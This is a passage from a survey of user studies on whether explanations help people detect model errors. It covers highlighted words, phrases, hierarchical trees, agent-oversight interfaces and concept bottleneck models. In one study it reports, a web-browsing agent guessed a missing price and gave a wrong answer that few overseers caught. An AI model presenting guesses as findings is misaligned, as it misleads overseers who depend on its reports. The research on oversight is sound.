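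Neither single words nor longer spans do better on every test of faithfulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) measures comprehensiveness, which is how often the prediction changes when the top-scoring parts of the input are removed, and sufficiency, which is how often it stays the same when only those parts remain. The tasks involved comparing two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. The explanations were single words, pairs of words or pairs of longer spans, with one member of each pair from each text. The researchers kept the number of words equal across the three types.

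Across 12 combinations of dataset, model and scoring technique, single words did best on comprehensiveness in 7, and span pairs did best on sufficiency in 7. A whole span keeps enough context for the model to reach the same answer but also contains words the model didn't need, which is consistent with both results. On the fact-checking data, however, span pairs often failed to beat randomly chosen words on sufficiency. The tests used BERT and BART, which are both small by current standards, and involved no human participants.

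Span pairs also matched people's own annotations better than single words did. This is a risk for overseers because a span can look like a sensible reason for a prediction while leaving out a word that changed it. Showing phrases nested inside sentences is one way to avoid choosing a single size.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a tool that lets users select any stretch of text to score as a unit. In its example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, has to say whether a restaurant would suit a customer who won't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the model correctly answers no. Sentence scores pick out the two relevant sentences, but they don't show whether the model used the fact that tartare is the only dish. The user then separates "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish" and scores the text again. Both phrases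 get high scores. The explanation's fidelity, which measures how closely the model's output follows the scores as the program removes or restores parts of the text, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

In an evaluation of the tool, ten people used it to make explanations. Four machine-learning specialists then compared these with the output of two automatic methods and chose the most helpful explanation from each set of three. They preferred the human-made version in 64% of comparisons, the multi-level method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues in 28%, and a version of SHAP that groups words automatically in 8%. These percentages are rough because each of the four specialists made only ten comparisons.

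They also measure preference rather than error detection. A user who picks out the phrases that ought to matter may get an explanation that makes the model's reasoning look better than it is. The fidelity score partly guards against this, but only if the user tries other ways of dividing the text. Novices rated the tool 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while people with machine-learning experience rated it 5.0.

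*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, found that the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. A few valued it for quick reading, and some wanted highlights alongside a written explanation. These opinions don't show which display helps people catch more errors.

### Highlighted words against highlighted sentences

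*More Than Words* includes the most direct comparison of words and sentences. Crowdworkers labelled either 50 film reviews as positive or negative, or 50 extracts from Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlighting covered 10% of the text, so the researchers cut off any sentence that ran past that limit. The average review had 232 words, so people in the sentence group typically saw one continuous passage of about 23 highlighted words, while people in the word group saw a similar number scattered through the review.

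| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews: minutes for 50 texts | 35.2 | 34.7 | 35.1 |
| Wikipedia tone: accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia tone: minutes for 50 texts | 38.2 | 52.2 | 34.1 |

The researchers' accuracy tests don't support their conclusion that sentence highlights are significantly better than word highlights. They set the significance threshold at 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05 because they were making several comparisons, and the difference between words and sentences missed this threshold for both film reviews (p = 0.03) and Wikipedia (p = 0.10). The three arms did not differ significantly on Wikipedia (p = 0.19). They did on film reviews (p = 0.001), but the largest gap was between word highlights and no highlights, and people with no highlights did best.

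Even those p-values are probably too small. The tests treat every judgement as independent, but each person made 50 of them, and the totals imply only 12 to 15 people in each arm. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,400 judgements in the film-review comparison of words and sentences would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones, and the p-value would be about 0.25.

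People took 18 minutes longer on the Wikipedia extracts with highlighted words than with highlighted sentences. But individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 and 19 minutes, so the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors. On film reviews, the times were practically the same.

One measure in the paper combines accuracy and time into a single rate, the amount of correct information a person's labels supply per second. On Wikipedia, this rate was more than 150% higher with sentences than with words. But the measure exaggerates small differences in accuracy when accuracy is close to chance. For example, on a two-way choice with equal numbers of each label, a rise from 61% to 65% accuracy nearly doubles the information in each answer. The standard deviations of these rates were also about as large as the rates.

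A more basic problem with applying this study to oversight is that the sample screens accompanying the paper show no model label. Participants labelled the texts themselves, with marks showing which parts had influenced a model, so they had no prediction to accept or reject. Even if they had seen predictions, there would have been few errors to catch. The BERT models were right on 92% of film reviews and 94% of Wikipedia articles, which suggests about four wrong predictions among the 50 reviews and three among the 50 articles. The paper doesn't report accuracy on those texts separately.

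The researchers suggest that highlights helped on Wikipedia because the task was harder. That may be right, but the improvement over no highlights was three percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Participants were also struggling with the task. Neutral articles make up 71% of the full dataset, so if the test extracts had the same mix, someone who always answered "neutral" would have outscored the participants in every arm.

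Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) came closer to testing error detection in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They chose product reviews and scientific abstracts that a small neural network had classified with low confidence, half of them wrongly. Participants saw the network's label, its probability, and the three strongest pieces of evidence for and against the label. They had to guess the true label without seeing the text. Correct answers earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and wrong answers lost the same amounts.

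Each piece of evidence was either a single word or a phrase of two to four words. LRP and a similar method, DeepLIFT, scored the words. A phrase's score was the sum of its words' scores, so the unit changed while the method stayed the same. Other arms showed words or phrases chosen at random. The average scores on texts the network had mislabelled were as follows.

| Evidence chosen by | Reviews: words | Reviews: phrases | Abstracts: words | Abstracts: phrases |
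|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.53 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Random choice | −0.43 | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

Phrases misled people less than words in all four comparisons that used LRP or DeepLIFT. Every score was still negative, meaning people usually accepted the wrong label. Random evidence did about as well as the best phrases. On abstracts, random phrases scored −0.25 and LRP phrases −0.26, and on reviews, random words matched LRP phrases at −0.43. People also saw two to four times as many words with phrases, so any advantage could come from seeing more of the text.

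One example shows how a phrase can expose an error. The network labelled a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised these as computer science and confidently rejected the label. "Distance" or "policy" alone would probably not have been enough. Some participants marked an explanation down for a badly chosen phrase, because the highlight ran across the end of a sentence.

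### Phrases that flag translation errors

Phrases have a clearer advantage in translation, where an error is often a mismatch between two pieces of text. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, the researchers explain a model that compares a sentence with its translation and gives a score R, which is positive when the meanings match. Their program first lists phrases that correspond across the two languages, along with phrases that have no counterpart. It deletes one phrase pair at a time and keeps the pairs whose deletion raises R by more than a small margin. Among these, it highlights the pair p with the highest value of

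R(S without p) × e^(−|p| / |S|)

where S is the pair of sentences and |p| and |S| are lengths in words. The exponential term favours short highlights. Suppose that deleting 4 words out of 40 raises R to 1.0, while deleting 16 words raises it to 1.2. The values are 1.0 × e^(−0.1) = 0.90 and 1.2 × e^(−0.4) = 0.80, so the program highlights the 4-word pair. When R is still negative after the deletion, the sign of the exponent flips so that shorter phrases keep their advantage. The program then deletes the highlighted pair and repeats the process until the meanings match or no deletion helps.

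The researchers first compared the methods' highlights with marks made by people on 418 English–French sentence pairs. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the phrase method scored 62 on the English side and 64 on the French. LIME and SHAP scored between 39 and 41, slightly below random highlighting. This was the only comparison with word-level methods, since both human studies compared phrase highlights with no highlights.

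In the first study, bilingual speakers looked for small differences in meaning between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. Each language had 50 sentence pairs, 15 of which differed in meaning, and three people in each arm judged every pair. In the second, people looked for serious errors in English translations from Portuguese. Ten of the 50 translations contained artificial errors from an existing test set, such as invented or untranslated text. In another ten, the researchers reversed the meaning by changing one or two words, for example replacing "benefits" with "harms". Five people in each arm judged every translation. The false alarm rates in this table follow from the precision figures in the paper.

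| | Catch rate without highlights | Catch rate with highlights | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, small differences | 78% | 86% | 16% | 9% |
| Spanish, small differences | 78% | 87% | 24% | 14% |
| Portuguese, all serious errors | 53% | 65% | 4% | 4% |
| Portuguese, reversed meanings | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Portuguese, other serious errors | 52% | 58% | – | – |

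These results are better than those of any word-highlight experiment. People caught more errors without raising more false alarms, so they became better at telling good translations from bad ones, not just more suspicious. The largest gain was for reversed meanings, which people without highlights often missed completely. Those without highlights usually noticed the other serious errors but sometimes rated them as minor, which counted as a miss.

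The samples were small. Each arm of the Portuguese study had 100 judgements of wrong translations, half of them on reversed meanings. The researchers report gains that are significant at the 5% level, which they tested by resampling individual judgements. But an ordinary two-sided test on the same proportions gives p-values of about 0.08 for all errors and 0.06 for reversed meanings. For the French and Spanish studies, they used a looser 10% threshold.

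The highlights also served as error flags rather than explanations. The researchers told participants only that the highlights came from an AI and indicated differences in meaning. They deliberately did not present them as reasons for a prediction. The underlying model detects differences in meaning, so its attributions coincide with the errors people were looking for. In review classification, a word that strongly influences the model is not usually a mistake, so the result may not carry over to that kind of task.

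The choice of test items probably helped too. The Portuguese study used only error-free translations that the researchers' model had also judged equivalent, which should have minimized misleading highlights. Even so, some participants complained of "a high percentage of false positives", and others worried that relying on the highlights would make them miss errors elsewhere. The study doesn't report how often people caught errors that the highlights had missed, although phrase highlights could do the most harm in those cases.

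A flag helps only if the overseer can check what it marks. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which were unsafe to share. They judged each translation first without help and then with one of four kinds of help. Error highlights on the Spanish text produced no significant improvement. Final accuracy was 65% with the highlights, 69% with a written assessment from a language model, and 72% with a translation back into English.

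The best result, 77%, came from a table of questions about the English original. Each question had two answers, one based on the original and one based on the translation after it was translated back into English. When the answers differed, participants could see, in a language they could read, that the translation might be wrong. Participants also rated the highlights lowest for helpfulness and trust. In three of the four groups, including those given highlights and question tables, participants judged safe translations more accurately than unsafe ones.

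### Sentences and passages as evidence

For a factual question, a phrase or sentence can contain the evidence a person needs to check the answer. González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, studied a system that found answers in Wikipedia. They recruited 525 crowdworkers, 75 in each of seven groups. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong, without looking anything up. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting.

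Some people heard the answers from a simulated voice assistant and others read them on a screen. The baseline group heard the answer and the system's confidence. Other groups also got the sentence that contained the answer, or the whole passage around it. One group of listeners heard a sentence-length summary of the passage's main points, which the researchers had written. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and catch rates, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

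| Display | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken: confidence only | 68.1% | 60% | 24% |
| Spoken: with sentence | 75.6% | 66% | 15% |
| On screen: with sentence | 74.7% | 68% | 19% |
| On screen: with passage | 77.6% | 70% | 15% |

All three displays with evidence significantly raised the catch rate and reduced false alarms compared with confidence alone. The comparison is most direct for the spoken sentence, because González and colleagues tested the confidence-only display in speech but not on screen. For the two screen displays, part of the gain could come from reading instead of listening.

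The study also compared sentences with passages within each medium, and the best length depended on the medium. On screen, people were slightly more accurate with passages than with sentences, but the difference was not significant. Passages also took longer, at 16.1 seconds per question compared with 10.4 for sentences. In speech, accuracy fell to 70.4% with passages, significantly lower than with sentences. Listeners can't skim or go back, and most people who heard the passages wanted them shorter.

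Shortening alone didn't solve the problem. People were significantly less accurate with the summaries (71.3%) than with single sentences, even though both took equally long to hear. González and colleagues think packing more facts into the same time overloads people's memory. So a display with more information can be harder to use even if it takes the same time or space.

Evidence sentences probably worked where word highlights had failed because they gave people new information. Someone reading a review already has the whole text, and highlights only change which words stand out. In this study, people without evidence had to judge an answer from memory and a confidence figure. A single evidence sentence could be enough to judge the answer, whereas a positive phrase in a review can't rule out a negative one later.

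People with evidence on screen still accepted about 30% of the wrong answers. In most of the cases that often misled people, the evidence made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a sentence about his life that never mentioned adoption. Another common cause was shared wording. When asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, the system answered 30. Its evidence said that 30 teams play in the National and American Leagues, with 15 in each, but many people still accepted the answer.

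Such mistakes could be more common in ordinary use, where weak evidence would also sometimes lead people to reject correct answers. Participants in the study could treat weak evidence as a sign of a wrong answer because the researchers left out questions where the system gave a right answer with irrelevant evidence.

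## Do hierarchical explanations help people judge a model?

A hierarchical explanation scores a model's input words and phrases in a tree. It might help an expert see where the model combined phrases wrongly, help someone pick the better of two models, or help an overseer catch a single wrong output. Each use needs its own evidence. In published examples, experts find combination errors, and a small experiment gives weak evidence that these explanations help people choose between models. Nobody appears to have tested whether they help overseers catch more wrong outputs.

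### How a program builds the tree

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced the best-known method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD scores phrases using an earlier technique, contextual decomposition (CD). Unlike deletion methods, CD leaves the text intact and tracks the contribution of a chosen group of words through the network. It expresses each layer's output as the sum of β, the part due to those words, and γ, the remainder. The value of β at the end of the network is the group's score.

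A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant, b, called the bias. The program can multiply β and γ by W separately, but the bias belongs to neither, so ACD shares it out in proportion to the size of the two results:

β(new) = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ(new) = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

Suppose the chosen words contribute 3.0 to one unit of the network, the other words contribute −1.0, and the bias is 0.4. The chosen words get three quarters of the bias, so β is 3.3 and γ is −0.9. They add up to 2.4, the unit's value.

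Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. ACD applies it to β alone and assigns the rest of the real output to γ. In the example, β stays at 3.3. If the chosen words had supplied the −0.9, β would become 0 and the reduction would be counted in γ, so the rule can hide a group's negative influence on a unit. The sentiment model in the study was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word and also multiplies signals together. For this model, CD leaves products that mix the chosen words with other words out of β.

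Scoring one group takes about as much computation as running the model once, so the program can try many groups. It scores every word, puts the highest-scoring ones in the tree, and then tries extending each of them by one adjacent word. It ranks the extended groups by what Singh and colleagues call the interaction score, which is a group's score minus the score of the group it grew from. The program keeps adding the highest-ranked groups until it has covered the whole text.

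Their illustration is the phrase "not very good". With invented scores, it might look like this.

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "very" | +0.1 |
| "good" | +0.8 |
| "very good" | +1.2 |
| "not very good" | −0.6 |

The program starts from "good", the highest-scoring word. Adding "very" raises the score by 0.4, and adding "not" then lowers it by 1.8. A reader of the tree can see that "very" strengthened "good" and that "not" reversed the result. The three separate word scores add up to +0.7, which would make the phrase look positive. The interaction score is slightly imprecise, because the drop of 1.8 includes the −0.2 that "not" scores alone.

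### Diagnosing a mistake with a tree

In the most persuasive example, the LSTM wrongly labelled a film review positive. The review said that a fine cast can't rescue an ordinary film. The ACD tree correctly gives "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one. The score turns wrongly positive only where the two phrases join. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned an incorrect positive interaction between them.

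Word scores alone would not show where the error arose, which a developer needs to know to choose training examples. A model that gets "ordinary" wrong needs different examples from one that gets both halves right but combines them badly.

The researchers already knew the label was wrong and used the tree to find out why, whereas an overseer has to decide whether it is wrong. To recognise the faulty join, an overseer must know what the two phrases mean together, and anyone who knows that can reject the label after reading the sentence. A tree might save effort on a document too long to read closely, but this example has only about a dozen words.

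ACD can also show when a correct output relies on the wrong features. In another example, an image classifier correctly identified a hockey puck but relied partly on the player's skates. A developer would want to know this, but an overseer judging only this image might reject the correct answer because of it.

These diagnoses also depend on the accuracy of the tree, which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) question in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Measuring the effect of joining two phrases requires a score for each phrase that doesn't depend on its neighbours, and ACD doesn't provide one. Its rule for sharing the bias uses γ, which comes from the rest of the sentence, so "a great ensemble cast" could get a different score in another review. The separate phrases' scores may therefore already include part of the effect of joining them.

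Their alternative, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the words around a phrase with others that a language model considers likely. The score of phrase p is

φ(p) = average of [ s(text with new neighbours) − s(same text with p masked) ]

where s is the model's output for the class in question. Jin and colleagues averaged over 20 sets of replacements for the ten words nearest the phrase. They then compared the scores with people's ratings of how positive each phrase was. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

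| Scoring method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Masking the phrase, neighbours unchanged | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP (adds up word scores) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

ACD did worse than masking the phrase. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with SHAP, came close to SOC even though it can't represent interactions. But matching human ratings doesn't make a score faithful. When a model misreads a phrase, a faithful score should disagree with people, and those are the cases that matter for finding errors. Misread phrases are unlikely to fully explain ACD's low result, since the LSTM classified 82% of the reviews correctly and BERT 92%.

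The method used to build the tree can also change the diagnosis. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduced HEDGE, which builds the tree from the top down by repeatedly splitting the text where the two parts interact least. In the paper, HEDGE and ACD gave different explanations of the same wrong prediction. A developer who saw only one of the trees would not know that the other method explained the error differently.

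In HEDGE's human evaluation, nine annotators saw only the highest-scoring feature of each text, at most five words long, and guessed the model's prediction. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE and 68% with ACD. This tests simulatability, but because nobody saw a tree, it measures how well each method picks one short phrase. It therefore doesn't settle which account to believe.

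Later methods have tried to improve the trees themselves. According to *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build them, HEDGE ignores interactions between words that aren't next to each other. A successor, HE, removes that restriction but is slow, and neither method uses grammar or meaning to decide which words belong together.

### Choosing between two models

Singh and colleagues also tested ACD on eleven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class. The students tried to pick the more accurate of two models that classified film reviews, handwritten digits or photographs. In each pair, one model was a copy of the other with some of its weights shuffled. The shuffling reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on digits, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on photographs.

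Each question showed both models' explanations for two examples. One model was right only on the first example and the other only on the second, so students couldn't choose between them by counting correct answers and had to judge which model's scores made more sense. Every student answered three questions for each combination of three tasks and four types of explanation, or 36 in all. The four types were ACD, CD without the tree, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which blanks out part of the input.

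On film reviews, students beat chance only with ACD or CD. They did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with CD. The comparison with CD matters most for granularity, because the two methods score in the same way but only ACD shows people the hierarchy. ACD's advantage on reviews may therefore come from the scores rather than the hierarchy.

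The results for photographs favour the tree more. Students beat chance only with ACD, and its lead over the other displays had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. For digits, all four displays gave similar results.

Eleven students answered three questions per task with each display, which gave 33 answers. At least 23 of those (70%) would have to be correct for the result to be significantly better than chance on an ordinary two-sided test. The students also saw the same three sets of examples with all four displays, so they may have carried an opinion about a model from one display to the next.

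Shuffled weights are also an unusual defect. They probably add noise to a model's scores, which odd phrases throughout the tree would reveal. A model that has learned a consistent but false rule, such as treating every mention of a password as fraud, could still produce a very tidy tree. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that people can use phrase scores to spot a damaged model, but no evidence about whether they can catch an intact model's errors.

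Choosing between models is part of oversight, as when a hospital compares two systems before buying one. The hospital can look at many examples and needs only an overall impression, but a doctor who checks one output gets a single tree and has to decide about that case. None of the students accepted or rejected an output, so the study has no catch rate or false alarm rate.

### Ranking displays by trust

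In the second half of the experiment, the students ranked the four displays by how much each made them trust the model, for three examples in each task. ACD was well ahead on photographs, with an average rank of 3.5 where 4 was the best, and its lead was also significant on film reviews (p < 0.005 for both).

All these examples came from the better model, which had classified every one correctly. The instructions told students they were looking at "the good model". Trust was the right response each time, so a display that made people trust everything would have scored just as well as one that helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. A fair test would have included wrong predictions and checked whether students trusted them less.

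Jin and colleagues followed the same procedure and asked people to rank displays by how much they would trust the model. On film reviews, people ranked SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). In a second task, the model identified relationships in a sentence, such as whether two people were siblings. For this task, people ranked a related method, which adds SOC's sampling of neighbours to CD, above CD alone (p < 0.000001).

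Their study can't show whether trees increase trust, because all four methods used the same tree for each film review and differed only in the scores they put on it. The tree was a standard grammatical analysis of the sentence. For the relationship task, they generated explanations only for correct predictions, so that result has the same problem as the earlier ranking. People evidently prefer some phrase scores to others, perhaps because those scores agree with their own reading of the text.

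### Nested displays since 2025

Recent user studies have moved on from small sentiment classifiers, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether people catch more wrong outputs with a tree of phrase scores than with a flat display of the same scores. Researchers have instead nested other material, such as a robot's decisions, a language model's written reasoning, or the log of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). The medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues also uses nested argument diagrams, but their scores express uncertainty.

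*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing hierarchical and flat explanations. It uses a robot that talks to groups and must decide whom to address and what kind of remark to make. A hierarchical version of the robot decides in stages, for instance whether to start a topic or respond to one before choosing between a question and a statement, while a flat version decides everything at once. Twenty people watched video clips with explanations derived from each version.

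When both explanations appeared side by side, people chose the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times. The other 12 times, they liked both or neither. This preference was significant (p = 0.014), but ratings of the explanations shown separately did not differ significantly. People predicted what the robot would do no better with either explanation than with none. The study didn't ask anyone to spot a bad decision, and its two sets of explanations came from different models, so they differed in more than format.

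*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested expandable displays of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. A second language model divided the reasoning into four phases and summarized each phase and subphase. In the hierarchical version, people saw the four phases as blocks and could click through to the subphases and then to the original text. A timeline version laid out the same material from left to right. Eighteen people each judged three problems, one with the hierarchy, one with the timeline and one with the raw text.

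People summarised the model's strategy better with either structured display, the hierarchy or the timeline, than with the raw text (a median score of 1.5 out of 2 versus 1.0). The hierarchy also significantly reduced the workload people reported, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the structured displays. But people were about equally accurate at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen were right with the raw text, 17 with the hierarchy and 16 with the timeline.

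The problems were too easy to reveal a difference; one asked for the total number of hair clips sold over two months. There were also probably no wrong answers to catch, since one participant remarked that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. The study does show that people can understand a long text much better without becoming measurably better at judging its conclusion, at least when the conclusion is easy to check.

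Two other systems gave people real errors to find, but neither was tested against a comparison display. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 16 participants used an interface that groups reasoning steps into nested sections and marks suspected errors in red. A mathematics student examined a 97-step calculation, saw that an earlier mistake had affected the final answer, and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had failed to borrow. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the researchers did not report how many errors participants found. Even a measured gain might have come from the red marks rather than the nesting. In a separate test, the program flagged about 80% of faulty sentences, but only about 31% of its flags were correct.

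*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a model that answers questions about document images and gives a chain of visual explanations. Seventeen people judged whether the explanations supported the answers, and they identified 88% of the correct predictions and 91% of the wrong ones. Using only the explanations, they could work out the right answer in 88% of the cases where the model was correct and 15% of those where it was wrong. The explanations for wrong answers apparently pointed to parts of the page that didn't contain the answer, which readers can check. None of the four parts of the evaluation showed predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how many of these errors people would have caught anyway.

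The best evidence on overviews that open into detail comes from Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Its standard display lists every action and lets people collapse groups of actions into summaries. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

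The second study compared three summaries, each of which opened into annotated screenshots. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation version was a written answer with clickable evidence. The Specification version listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full log. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

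| Display | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs not accepted | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 542 seconds |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. Each display had its own tasks, with only two wrong outputs per display, so the errors in the Specification tasks may have been easier to see. Even if every judgement were independent, the gap between Flowchart and Specification would have a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, and automatically generated summaries might leave out the assumption that matters.

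Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The Flowchart showed that process at the top level, but the errors tended to be in the details underneath. In the first study, several people said they checked further only when something in the result looked wrong. An expandable display therefore depends on the top level to make people suspicious. The film review's error would raise suspicion because it occurred where two large phrases met near the top of the tree, but a guessed ticket price several clicks down would not.

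Participants wanted an overview with details on demand, so for the third study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the Specification design and connected it more closely to the agent's actions. It helped people find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, although 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right with the new interface than without it.

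## Do concept-level explanations help people resist wrong predictions?

In the largest experiment on concept-level explanations, people who saw which concepts a model had detected in emails, such as time pressure, caught more of its errors than people who saw only its label. Seeing the concepts did not help people catch more errors on photographs of birds. Other studies suggest that people who agree with a model's answer tolerate poor concepts.

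### How a concept bottleneck model works

In a concept bottleneck model, every answer has to pass through a short list of concepts. An encoder, g, takes the input x and estimates how strongly each concept is present. A simple predictor, f, turns those estimates into a label:

y = f(g(x))

Because f receives nothing except the concepts, a person can change one of them and see the label update.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues give the example of a sparrow whose striped chest the encoder has missed. Their encoder scores each concept from −1 (absent) to +1 (present). The predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It predicts a Savannah sparrow if the total is positive and a Le Conte's sparrow if it is negative. The numbers in this table are invented.

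| Concept | Weight | Encoder's estimate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.40 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.40 |
| Plain sides | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.18 |
| Crested head | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| White throat | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.54 |
| Striped chest | +1.1 | −0.5 | −0.55 |

The total, t, is −0.11. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) converts it into a 47% probability of a Savannah sparrow, so the model wrongly answers Le Conte's. A person who can see the stripes clicks "striped chest", and the program changes that estimate to +1. The feature's contribution becomes +1.10, the total rises to 1.54, and the model gives the correct species, Savannah sparrow, an 82% probability.

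The interface showed overseers a blue box for each concept the encoder had detected and a grey box for each one it had not. It did not show the strength of each estimate, which the predictor used, so two birds with identical boxes could get different labels. Clicking a box also set its concept to full strength. If the encoder had instead detected the stripes with an estimate of +0.5, the probability would have been 73%.

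Correcting the concepts fixes a wrong label only if the error comes from the encoder. Bogani and colleagues tested this by giving the predictor the concept annotations from their datasets instead of the encoder's estimates. Accuracy rose from 81% to 100% on birds but only from 92.3% to about 93% on emails, so almost as many emails would be mislabeled even with accurate concepts. The perfect score on birds was easier to reach because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same annotations and the researchers chose concepts on which the two species differ.

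### Catching wrong labels

Bogani and colleagues analysed answers from 705 people, of whom 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent and 342 had to tell the two sparrows apart. Each person either worked without AI, saw only the model's label, saw the label with its six concepts, or saw the same concepts and could edit them. Everyone judged ten items, eight that the model had classified correctly and two that it had classified wrongly, and nobody learned whether their own answers were right. People with AI support read in their instructions that the system could make mistakes.

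| Accuracy | No AI | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, overall | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Emails, model wrong | – | 55% | 68% | – |
| Birds, overall | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds, model wrong | ≈69% | ≈55% | ≈50% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the published averages and could be off by up to five points because of rounding.

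Showing people the concepts raised their catch rate on emails (their accuracy on items the model got wrong) from 55% to 68%. The p-value was 0.047 after correction for twelve comparisons, and would be about 0.004 without it. The averages imply that both groups wrongly rejected about 13% of the correct labels, so people who saw concepts became better at telling right labels from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. None of the word-highlight experiments described earlier found a comparable gain.

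However, people who saw the concepts did no better on these emails than people without AI. A wrong label probably drew some people away from an answer they would otherwise have got right, and the concepts helped them resist it. The catch rate with editable concepts was between those of the other two AI arms and did not differ significantly from either.

In both concept arms, the instructions defined each concept and told people which class it suggested, for example that time pressure suggests fraud. People in the other arms didn't get this guidance. Some of the gain could therefore come from training in how to spot fraud, which a designer could provide without any explanations. The researchers also removed senders' addresses, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. In a real inbox, where people can see the address, the concepts might help less. The result may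 also depend on which six wrongly classified emails were in the pool.

On birds, people shown concept explanations outperformed people without AI only on photographs the model got right, where they were 16 points more accurate. On the photographs it got wrong, they seem to have been less accurate than people without AI, although this difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.058). They were also about as likely to accept a wrong label as people who saw the label alone. The study had four misclassified photographs and about 170 judgements of them in each arm, so it could have missed a gain or loss of about 12 points.

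Comparisons with the no-AI arm in the bird study need some caution. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the no-AI arm. They then assigned the last 151 recruits to whichever arms still needed people. Restricting the analysis to the first 400, whom they had assigned at random, did not change the results.

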